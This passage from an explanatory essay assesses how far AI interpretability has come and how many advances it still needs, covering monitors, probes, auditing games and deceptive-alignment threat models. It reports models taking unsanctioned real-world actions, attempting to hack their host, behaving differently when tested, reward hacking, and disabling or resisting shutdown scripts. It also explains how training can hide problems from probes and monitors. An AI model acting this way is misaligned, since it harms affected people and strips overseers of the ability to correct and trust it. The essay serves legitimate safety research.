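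That is a modest result for interpretability on a question that seems well suited to it. A black-box method also failed here. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A monitor that read the model's activations might have been less easily misled, but the weak interpretability evidence gives little reason to assume so.

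Another incident occurred in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Lindsey cites both investigations as examples of why interpretability is needed, since such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

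### Monitoring models at work

A monitor has to find incidents cheaply among a very large number of harmless transcripts, whereas an investigation starts with a known incident.

Verbalizers take a lot of compute to use this way. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full, and the runs in the September investigation each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Investigators therefore have to choose which parts to examine, and can easily miss the important one.

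Probes need far less compute because each reading takes little more than a dot product. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to obtain a reward, and describes probes that detect it in real time. This use is promising because cheating may leave few traces in a long transcript. However, Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, since it could sell this kind of product.

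Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He is also concerned that models' written reasoning will reveal less, based partly on Claude Mythos 5.2 and partly on OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. In its search for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search turned up the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. A monitor that raised a false alarm on just one transcript in a thousand would have flagged about

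$$481{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 481{,}000$$

harmless ones. A white-box monitor could still be useful as one stage of such a search, but someone would have to measure its error rates on ordinary transcripts first.

### Putting single neurons to work

Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of problem. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could do some of the same jobs as probes without any training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them, automated descriptions of them, and the words that the Jacobian lens associates with their output.

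The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's test of SAEs, an ordinary probe beat the more interpretable alternative. So there is still little reason to monitor with neurons where good labels exist. The neurons did better at steering, changing the model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training.

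Shone and Dunlap tested an auditing method that compares each neuron in a model before and after extra training. In models with planted problems, such as backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), the comparison helped an auditor find what the training had added. The method requires access to both versions of the model.

The most useful result for safety concerns unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Developers can check it by seeing whether the model gets more questions about the subject wrong. The researchers tested public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on the questions would therefore have made these models look safer than they were. The neurons helped to show how the methods hid the knowledge.

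### Which of the three bars has interpretability met?

Interpretability has probably met the first bar, helping people find and fix particular problems, since that takes only one good case. The faulty translation data is the clearest example of a real problem. The discovery by agents of the cause of the reward-model behaviour, without any training data, is better evidence that the tool made the difference, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the same audit without the tool. Both cases come from the company that built the tool, so this conclusion would be much more secure if an outside team replicated them.

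The field is far from the second bar, reliable detection of most problems. Even the best tool in the benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues, which was black-box, missed 42 per cent of the time with ten guesses per run. Anthropic's real audits have also had at least one serious miss. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing, which included interpretability and behavioural tests, did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later showed.

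Nobody has come close to the third bar, showing that a model is not deceiving its overseers. Results in the benchmark were worst for the models most like deceptive ones, which were trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing. Across all the tools, the agent found the hidden behaviour in these models 22.2 per cent of the time, even though each model hid only one narrow habit and the agent knew there was something to find. No tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

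The Mythos 5 investigation was easier still in one respect, because the investigators knew exactly what the model had done and when. Even with full access to its activations at those moments, they could draw only a weak conclusion about whether it meant what it wrote. To rule out deception, they would have to answer the same question about a model that had done nothing suspicious, at every point where it might be hiding something.

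## How many more advances are needed?

Few researchers answer this question with a number. Some estimate how much people already understand. Amodei has put it at "maybe" 3 per cent of how neural networks work, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, while Hilton's estimate for top models, reported in *Media Monitor*, was below 0.01 per cent. The number of missing advances is hard to infer from these estimates, because understanding the rest might take a dozen new ideas or a single one that researchers can apply repeatedly. In 2025 Amodei also wrote that several breakthroughs had convinced him the field was "on the right track", but this does not imply any particular number of remaining advances.

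The most explicit counts are lists of things that have to work. Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) describes eight levels of progress. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center listed four necessary ingredients in 2026. Every other count here is an inference from someone's argument.

### Hubinger's eight levels

Hubinger's levels combine two scales. One is how much of a model the tools cover, and whether they still work on a deceptive model, meaning one that is deceptively aligned and may try to evade them. The other is how the tools relate to training:

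| | Chosen parts of a model | Anything in a model that isn't deceptive | Anything in a model, even a deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the finished model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Stay truthful when developers train the model on the tools' output | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

Level 7 appears twice because Hubinger expects the two tasks to be equally hard. A deceptive model could hide its plans once it had them, so he suspects researchers would have to watch the plans develop.

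The bottom row matters because developers will want to fix the problems they find. Suppose they penalise a model whenever a tool detects that it has the goal of collecting gold coins. Training might remove the goal, or it might leave the goal in place and change the model so that the tool no longer detects it.

At level 6, Hubinger would start to believe that solving alignment is "solidly within reach". Developers could then reliably give a model the internal properties they wanted, as long as it never became deceptive. They could try to prevent deception by training away a property that deception requires. For example, a deceptively aligned model has to care about what happens after the current training step, so developers might train models to plan only a short way ahead. This works only if deception does require that property. Hubinger points out that a model with a short planning horizon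 might still cooperate with later versions of itself, and so behave much like one with a long horizon.

Hubinger considers level 7 harder than level 6 because the opponent is cleverer. At level 6, the tools have to withstand gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. It does not plan, but it has direct access to the weights and far more computing power than a single run of the model. The opponent at level 7 is a model that may reason as well as the people checking it. Such a model could decide to behave well until something very unusual happened, even if it knew nothing about the tools. Hubinger compares this to a person learning to fool a lie detector.

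He expected to be wrong in various ways and thought researchers would solve the levels in pieces. He left out models designed to be easier to understand (OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a later example) because he thought they would help but not be enough.

### How far up the levels is the field?

Level 1 requires a robust understanding of most of the important parts of most trained models, and work on it is well under way but unfinished. In 2022 Hubinger saw scale as the main obstacle, and thought that enough researchers using the methods of the time might reach Level 1 for a few important models. There turned out to be other obstacles too. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, but larger dictionaries didn't fix absorption or make different training runs learn the same features. The outlook improved in 2026. If Cammarata is right, most neurons already have one main function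 that people can understand, and Goodfire's AI agents can write useful descriptions of them. Attention is less well understood, and circuit tracing still fails on most prompts.

Level 2 requires understanding why the parts developed. Hubinger's example of early progress was research on the sudden change during training when induction heads form. Cammarata has since followed individual neurons as they developed during training, and Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's foreign-language answers to faulty training data. These results explain some neurons and one fault, but level 2 requires explaining most of the important changes that training makes.

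Hubinger described progress on level 3 as "essentially nonexistent" in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains the difficulty using its imaginary three-neuron model, in which the cat direction is (0.8, 0, 0.35). If developers penalise activations in that direction while the model still has to predict texts about cats, training can move the concept to another direction, such as (0, 0.9, 0). The dot product with the old direction is zero, so the probe no longer detects cats, but later layers can still use the concept.

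Suppressing a concept after training can backfire too. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found features for security risks and unsafe code patterns that were active when the model tried to hack the computer it was running on. When Anthropic suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that the model had also been using them to recognise when it shouldn't do something.

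Goodfire is trying to make this kind of training work. Its *intentional design* sets out the aim of using interpretability to steer training. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026) describes an early demonstration in which probes helped train a model to make up fewer false statements. To reach level 3, Goodfire would also have to show that the probes stay accurate after training, and that the same is true for most other properties researchers can detect.

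Level 4 would let researchers determine whether a non-deceptive model has a given property anywhere in it, such as knowledge of a particular fact. Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning is a small step towards this, because it indicated that models still had hazardous knowledge that their answers no longer revealed. Hubinger recommended auditing games for working on level 4 directly, but even the best tools still miss planted behaviours too often for a search that finds nothing to be strong evidence that a behaviour is absent.

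Results at this level also depend on the assumption that the model is not deceptive, which level 4 tools can't check. That assumption may be reasonable for now. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned to him, though he remained very worried about future ones.

The work of 2025 and 2026 is far from reaching levels 5 to 8. To train models to plan only a short way ahead, developers would need to know the furthest ahead a model ever plans. For about half the poems it examined, Anthropic's team could not even tell whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the next rhyme. As for level 7, auditing agents usually failed on the models that most resembled deceptive ones, even though nobody had trained those models to evade tools that read their internals.

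No level is finished, and six remain before Hubinger's tipping point. Reaching it may well take more than six advances, because the toy models, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and activation verbalizers were all major advances, and together they have not completed level 1. But researchers might be able to skip some of the work that Hubinger thought had to come first, since verbalizers gave useful readings of a model's activations before anyone had explained most of its parts.

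### Does an explanation have to cover 99 per cent?

How many more advances are needed also depends on how complete an explanation must be. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 written dialogue with Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka, Ryan Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a large model would need to cover about 99 per cent of its performance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude baseline has a loss of 5.00, a weaker model 2.05 and a stronger model 2.00. Researchers replace the stronger model with their explanation of it, and the loss rises to 2.05. The share of performance explained is

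$$\frac{5.00 - 2.05}{5.00 - 2.00} = \frac{2.95}{3.00} \approx 98.3\%$$

The explanation predicts text no better than the weaker model does, so it may have left out everything that makes the stronger model different. An explanation that covered 90 per cent would have a loss of 2.30, far worse than the weaker model's. An explanation would have to cover 99.2 per cent to recover half of the stronger model's lead.

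Greenblatt's rough estimate for real models was similar. He thought that if the baseline predicted tokens from simple frequency statistics, an explanation covering less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would perform like its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Dangerous abilities are likely to be ones that weaker models lack, so he worried that researchers could explain 90 per cent of performance and cover only abilities that were never a safety concern.

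Results from OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 supported his view the following year. The autoencoder's reconstruction scored 98.2 per cent against an even cruder baseline, but GPT-4 performed like a much weaker model when it ran on that reconstruction.

Explanations of single components fell much further short of 99 per cent. The participants guessed that the simple rule for induction heads explained about 10 to 20 per cent of what those heads contribute. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. His students explained 77 per cent of its effect with a loose version of their account, and 30 to 40 per cent with a more specific one.

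Nanda called Greenblatt's argument compelling but doubted the conclusion. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from "a few crucial places" where only GPT-4 got the answer right. In the invented example, the stronger model's average lead of 0.05 could come from a lead of 0.05 on every token, or from a lead of 5.00 on one token in a hundred and none on the rest.

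In the second case, an explanation could be exactly right on the crucial tokens and 0.30 worse than the model on all the others. Its loss would be

$$2.00 + 0.99 \times 0.30 \approx 2.30$$

so it would cover only 90 per cent of performance, yet it would include everything that the stronger model adds. Nanda cited a study of smaller models in which larger ones mainly differed by predicting more tokens almost perfectly. He acknowledged that applying this to GPT-4 was speculative.

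Greenblatt accepted that an explanation with a low score might cover the important abilities, but researchers could not tell from the score whether it did. They would have to test it on tasks where the stronger model does much better than the weaker one. In one of the dialogue's examples, GPT-4 solves 50 per cent of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20 per cent, so an explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40 per cent would be impressive. Greenblatt expected reaching 40 per cent to be about as hard as explaining 98 per cent of performance on ordinary text, because writing programs uses so much of the model.

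They agreed more closely about the hardest goal. Nanda thought ruling out deception by listing every feature in a model would probably require something like 99.9 per cent. He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he became convinced that even ordinary uses required 99 per cent, because models seemed to him to contain many untidy rules of thumb.

In the comments on the dialogue, John Wentworth suggested that researchers could take a smaller step by looking for a few variables that almost completely determine some other part of a model's computation. They could then rule out everything else as irrelevant to that part, even before they understood how it worked. He thought 99 per cent was a sensible standard here too. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research was already looking for such variables, and that researchers could not reach 99 per cent even on pieces of behaviour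 while keeping the circuits small.

Lucius Bushnaq argued that sparse autoencoders look for the wrong kind of variable. He imagined a model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request into fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever animal they describe. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", even though those layers draw using the fifty quantities and don't use the names.

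The commenter nostalgebraist replied that language models do a huge number of tasks, but only about one is relevant at any moment. A dictionary with limited room might then keep the fifty quantities instead of giving every animal its own feature. A real case from 2025 lies somewhere in between. Haiku's ten character-count features were fairly accurate but turned out to be pieces of a single quantity. If Bushnaq is right, the field still needs at least one advance, a general way to find the variables a model computes with.

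### The case for aiming at full understanding

The broadest survey of what is missing is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues published in a journal in September 2025. It covers problems with the methods, problems in applying them, and social and institutional problems. They divide reverse engineering into three steps, each with open problems: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. They think the first step is hard because networks do not naturally divide into the units their designers gave them, such as neurons and attention heads. Cammarata now disputes this for neurons. Sharkey and colleagues do not count the missing advances, but one for each step would make three.

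Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, argues that researchers should still aim to solve such problems. His essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared in December 2025, just as Google DeepMind's team was turning to more immediate problems. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has since done the same.

Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small, possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger shows the program's full state and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

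Gao does not think the field is close. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. One strict test, causal scrubbing, checks an explanation of a model by replacing the model's activations with activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is complete, the model's performance should stay the same. Gao sees the zero scores as useful because they leave plenty of room to measure progress. But they also discourage researchers from using strict tests, since a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an older, looser one.

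Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of GPT-2 Small with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had at least 24 × 64 = 1,536 channels, and it did not explain the MLP layers at all. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his team trained its models to be simple, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing model.

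Gao hopes that better tests will lead to a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Researchers could study it for recurring patterns, use those patterns to make their methods more efficient, and then build an interpretable GPT-2. This implies at least two more advances. Researchers would need to explain a whole small model well enough to pass strict tests, and then find a way to use what they learn to explain much larger ones. The second step might take several advances, since every new generation of models could need its own improvements.

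One reply to the essay questions whether the goal makes sense, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question about the model perfectly, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in it made the answer wrong. Approximate answers are also hard to trust, because models sometimes compensate when researchers disable a component, and some attention heads work against the model's final answer. The commenter still liked most of the research that Gao recommends and thought it more likely to apply to future systems.

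Another commenter defends full understanding with an argument similar to Hubinger's for level 3. The more developers rely on a partial tool to correct their models, the more training rewards models that hide problems from it. Someone who understood the mechanism behind a problem could correct its cause and check whether the problem had moved elsewhere.

### Estimating the risk from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has a plan in which an algorithm uses the explanation, so people may not need to read it. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, start from a simple scheme. A detector $C$ gives a model's output a score of 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Developers search for the distribution of inputs $D$ that makes the average score as high as possible:

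$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

At the same time, they train the model $M$ to make this average as low as possible.

The obvious way to measure the average is to run the model on many random inputs, which works badly for rare events. If one output in a billion is catastrophic, a million runs will contain no catastrophe about 99.9 per cent of the time. To estimate a probability $p$ to within a typical error of 10 per cent, developers would need roughly

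$$n \approx \frac{1}{p \times 0.1^2} = \frac{1}{10^{-9}\times 0.01} = 10^{11}$$

runs, or a hundred billion.

ARC wants to calculate such averages from the weights instead, using what it calls mechanistic estimators. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling. These estimators must not rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies inside the model, so a correlation between two neurons on a hundred inputs does not count as evidence that they are correlated in general. Behaving well only when watched would not improve a model's estimate, because the estimate would not depend on watching it.

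In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) gives his own view of what the plan needs. First, the estimators have to work for many kinds of computation. Second, ARC needs tools that detect structure as training adds it to the weights and turn it into advice for the estimators. Third, it needs a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which no simple formula describes. Fourth, it needs a precise mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for. An optional fifth is a tool that can detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons.

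Winer's list implies three missing advances in interpretability, if each ingredient takes one and we leave out the definition of good behaviour, which is not an interpretability problem. If all three worked, developers could detect deceptive alignment and train it away, which is roughly what Hubinger's level 8 requires. Three is a small number of advances for such a large step, and each ingredient may be very hard.

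Most of the published progress is on the estimators. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method that estimates a network's average output without running it, and is more accurate than sampling when the network is wide. The networks were untrained and had random weights. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case, or starting point, of a proof by induction. He expects trained networks, which correspond to the inductive step, to be much harder. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several other problems, but none of them involve learned weights.

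ARC had also hoped to prove something stronger, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a certain margin. After $n$ runs, the average squared error of sampling is proportional to $1/n$, so the sum of these errors over all $n$ is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents estimators that achieve this for several problems. It also reports that an internal OpenAI model found and proved a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that the estimators match sampling. But estimators that only match sampling would need just as much computation to estimate the probability of one-in-a-billion events, so ARC needs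 much better estimators to be possible for the systems that developers care about.

### The count depends on the bar

| What interpretability has to do | Implied number still missing | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Help people find and fix particular problems | 0 | Inferred from cases where it has already helped |
| Reliably detect most problems in models that aren't deceptive | 2 to 4 | Inferred from Hubinger: levels 1 and 4, and perhaps 2 and 3 |
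| Explain a whole model | 2 or 3, probably more | Inferred from Gao's route and from the three steps of Sharkey and colleagues |
| Estimate the risk of rare catastrophes from the weights | 3, plus a definition of good behaviour | Inferred from Winer's four ingredients |
| Prevent deception by training away something it requires | 6 | Hubinger's levels 1 to 6 |
| Train away deception in a model that already deceives | 8 | All of Hubinger's levels |

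The range in the second row reflects two possible routes to level 4. Hubinger thinks level 4 requires level 1. He also guesses that the easiest way to reach level 4 is through level 3, which he expects to require level 2.

The numbers can be compared only within Hubinger's list, because a level, a step and an ingredient are different things. His list shows how strongly the answer depends on the goal. Someone who wants reliable detection of ordinary faults could reasonably say the field needs two more advances, while someone who wants to remove deception from a model that is hiding it could say eight, even if they agree about every result so far.

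Cammarata's findings would reduce most of these counts by no more than one, since readable neurons help mainly with level 1. The second row may also be further away than its small number suggests. After OpenAI released GPT-6 with design changes that seemed to make its written reasoning less informative, some people proposed using interpretability instead of reading that reasoning. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts in alignment and interpretability replied that interpretability was not yet good enough. Some researchers doubt that any number of advances would give enough certainty for the last two rows.

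## Why do some researchers expect no number of advances to give certainty?

A count of missing advances assumes the field would reach its goal if it made them all. Neel Nanda doubts this for the hardest goals, because he does not expect current lines of research to produce safeguards reliable enough for a superintelligent system. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks explaining models mechanism by mechanism was the wrong goal. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to work that can help before anyone fully understands a model, so their plans depend much less on how many advances are missing.

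### Nanda's case against high reliability

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda says he once accepted the argument that overseers need interpretability to know whether a model is safe. According to that argument, a capable deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. He still thinks black-box methods are deeply flawed, but he now thinks interpretability can't meet the standard the argument sets for them either.

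Interpretability tools make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check the results against, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deception. These problems arise even if the model isn't trying to hide anything, and they make each other worse. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive, and that a test catches 90 per cent of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. If a model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls from 10 per cent to

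$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

To bring this down to 0.1 per cent, the test would have to catch 99.1 per cent of deceptive models. To be 95 per cent confident that it did, researchers would have to try it on about 330 models they knew to be deceptive and catch every one. The only such models available are ones that researchers have trained to misbehave, which may be easier to catch than a model that became deceptive on its own.

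Without known answers, researchers can also mistake chance patterns for findings. Méloux and colleagues explain that the dead salmon seemed to respond to pictures because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. A search through an SAE's features carries the same risk. If a researcher searches 34 million features for ones related to deception, and each irrelevant feature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking relevant, about 34,000 irrelevant features will look relevant. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. They also warn that some questions may not be identifiable, meaning several explanations would fit the evidence equally well.

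Nanda's conclusion covers every known method of evaluating or monitoring a superintelligent system, "with interpretability or otherwise". He says he isn't very confident in this forecast, and he makes an exception for major breakthroughs, such as a change in how developers train language models. AI systems might also do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research before superintelligence arrives, and they could do things that are impractical for people, such as inspecting every SAE feature in detail. Goodfire's agents already do something similar when they experiment on neurons and describe them. But more labour would not fix a faulty dictionary of features, so these AI systems would need better methods too.

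One possible reply is that developers don't have to prove a model free of deception if they can run their explanation in its place. If the explanation reproduced 99.9 per cent of the model's performance, they could discard the unexplained part along with any deception in it. No existing explanation of a large model comes close. Deception could also remain in the explained part. For example, an SAE passes on the exact activity of each feature, which may carry information that isn't in the feature's label.

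Nanda proposes combining imperfect safeguards. Suppose that reading a model's written reasoning misses 10 per cent of deceptive models and an interpretability tool misses 30 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, only 3 per cent of deceptive models get past both. Even a mediocre tool is therefore worth having if it fails in different cases from the others. But if 2 per cent of deceptive models are capable enough to fool every test, adding tests cannot bring the miss rate below 2 per cent. Nanda therefore expects combined safeguards to help most with powerful systems that are not yet superintelligent.

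He also thinks interpretability is better at showing that a model is misaligned than at ruling it out. Researchers can follow up a suspicious reading by changing the activations to see how the behaviour changes, or by looking for a cause in the training data, but a clean reading gives them nothing to follow up. Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

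### Can a short explanation describe a huge model?

Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader case the same month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard AI models as complex systems, in which a huge number of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part shows. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

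Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave something out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018 when he said that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians in images, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

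The argument is strongest against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, which few researchers are trying to do. A paragraph can describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, but it couldn't replace Haiku, which uses other mechanisms for other questions. A full explanation can be much longer, because no one person has to remember it all. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. A list with a 100-character description of each of its 2.6 million poles would take up 260 megabytes, about a two-hundredth as much. A person couldn't learn a list that long, but software could search it. The list would leave out how the neurons work together, and nobody knows how much space describing that would take.

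Other evidence supports the idea that models are hard to understand partly because complexity makes them efficient. OpenAI's weight-sparse models are much easier to explain, but they need far more computation to reach the same ability.

### How the argument has held up

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had made an earlier case of this kind, arguing that most of the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce risk were unconvincing or had better alternatives. Several of the examples from 2025 look different now:

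| Method | The criticism in 2025 | Findings since then |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Neurons respond to unrelated things, and typical images are hard to interpret | Cammarata blames the tools and the old design, and can read nearly every neuron in the last layer of a retrained model |
| Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most | The maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model | Newer methods can also give plausible explanations of random networks |
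| Finding the texts that most activate a neuron in BERT, a language model | A clear pattern disappeared when researchers used different texts | Goodfire's neuron descriptions still need testing on unusual texts |
| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights | It took months, and the explanation worked less well after a small change in format | Tracing one prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku takes hours, but gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts |
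| Sparse autoencoders | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests | They remain useful for finding things nobody was looking for |

Hendrycks and Hiscott's statement that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" is now out of date. In 2026 Anthropic used a verbalizer to trace a real fault to bad training data, and auditing agents found the cause of a planted behaviour without seeing any training data. Hendrycks and Hiscott also called it an assumption that models reason in steps people can understand. Some of the reasoning does work that way, since replacing an unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from eight legs to six.

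Researchers are still getting better at finding such steps. The Jacobian lens gives equal weight to every starting position when it averages over texts, and some positions add mostly noise. The J++ lens, described in Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, sorts each layer's activations into clusters and makes a conversion table for each cluster. It then combines the tables, largely discarding the clusters that give poor readings. It finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the Jacobian lens does, though Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

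The point about unusual cases has held up much better. Smith, Nanda and colleagues think networks have some clear structure, which explains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They believe interpretability's successes came from the clear structure, and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. Tigges and colleagues have since described neurons well enough to restore much of their effect, but only one neuron at a time and only when it is strongly active.

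testingthewaters wants the descriptions tested on unusual inputs, including glitch tokens, which are rare pieces of text that make a model behave strangely. It is also unclear how well the results apply to commercial models with unpublished designs.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to study what goes on inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. Much of the useful work since then fits their advice. Probes, steering, the Jacobian lens and verbalizers all work with whole activations and do not need a list of circuits. So the argument against seeking a full parts list has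 held up better than the argument against interpretability as a whole.

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) raise a more philosophical objection. They argue that the field treats abstractions and statistical artefacts as if they were real things inside the model. This is a fair warning about labels such as "the deception feature". But if researchers can swap one concept for another inside a model and the answer changes to match, the concept is more than a label, at least for that task. Researchers still need to compare their explanation of such results with alternatives, as Méloux and colleagues recommend.

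### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team responded to slow progress by changing how it measures progress. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had been disappointed by ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 trying to lower SAEs' reconstruction error without making more features active. But nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a slightly lower error would let them do. They learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

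The team now starts with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of very capable AI go well. It then chooses a proxy task, something measurable that researchers can attempt on current models. If the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model. The team tries simple methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops a new method only when those fail.

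Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising them. Lindsey's team calculated a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. SAE features worked no better than this simple vector, and the researchers didn't need to know in detail how the model recognised tests. The vector might in principle have caused some of the misbehaviour, if it also contained concepts related to misalignment. Smith, Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but think it is important to check.

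In another investigation, the DeepMind team did not use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown had priority, it always complied, so a short prompt was enough in this case to distinguish confusion from a desire to survive. However, the organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification.

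Smith, Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly value work that would help if very capable AI arrives in two to five years. They do not rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering could succeed, and regard it as one bet among several. They also allow some basic research. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but must then find a task that tests what they learned.

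One such project compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of sentences where the reasoning model went back to reconsider, such as those beginning with "Wait". The researchers guessed that the base model could also reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

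### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had made a similar change. The team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

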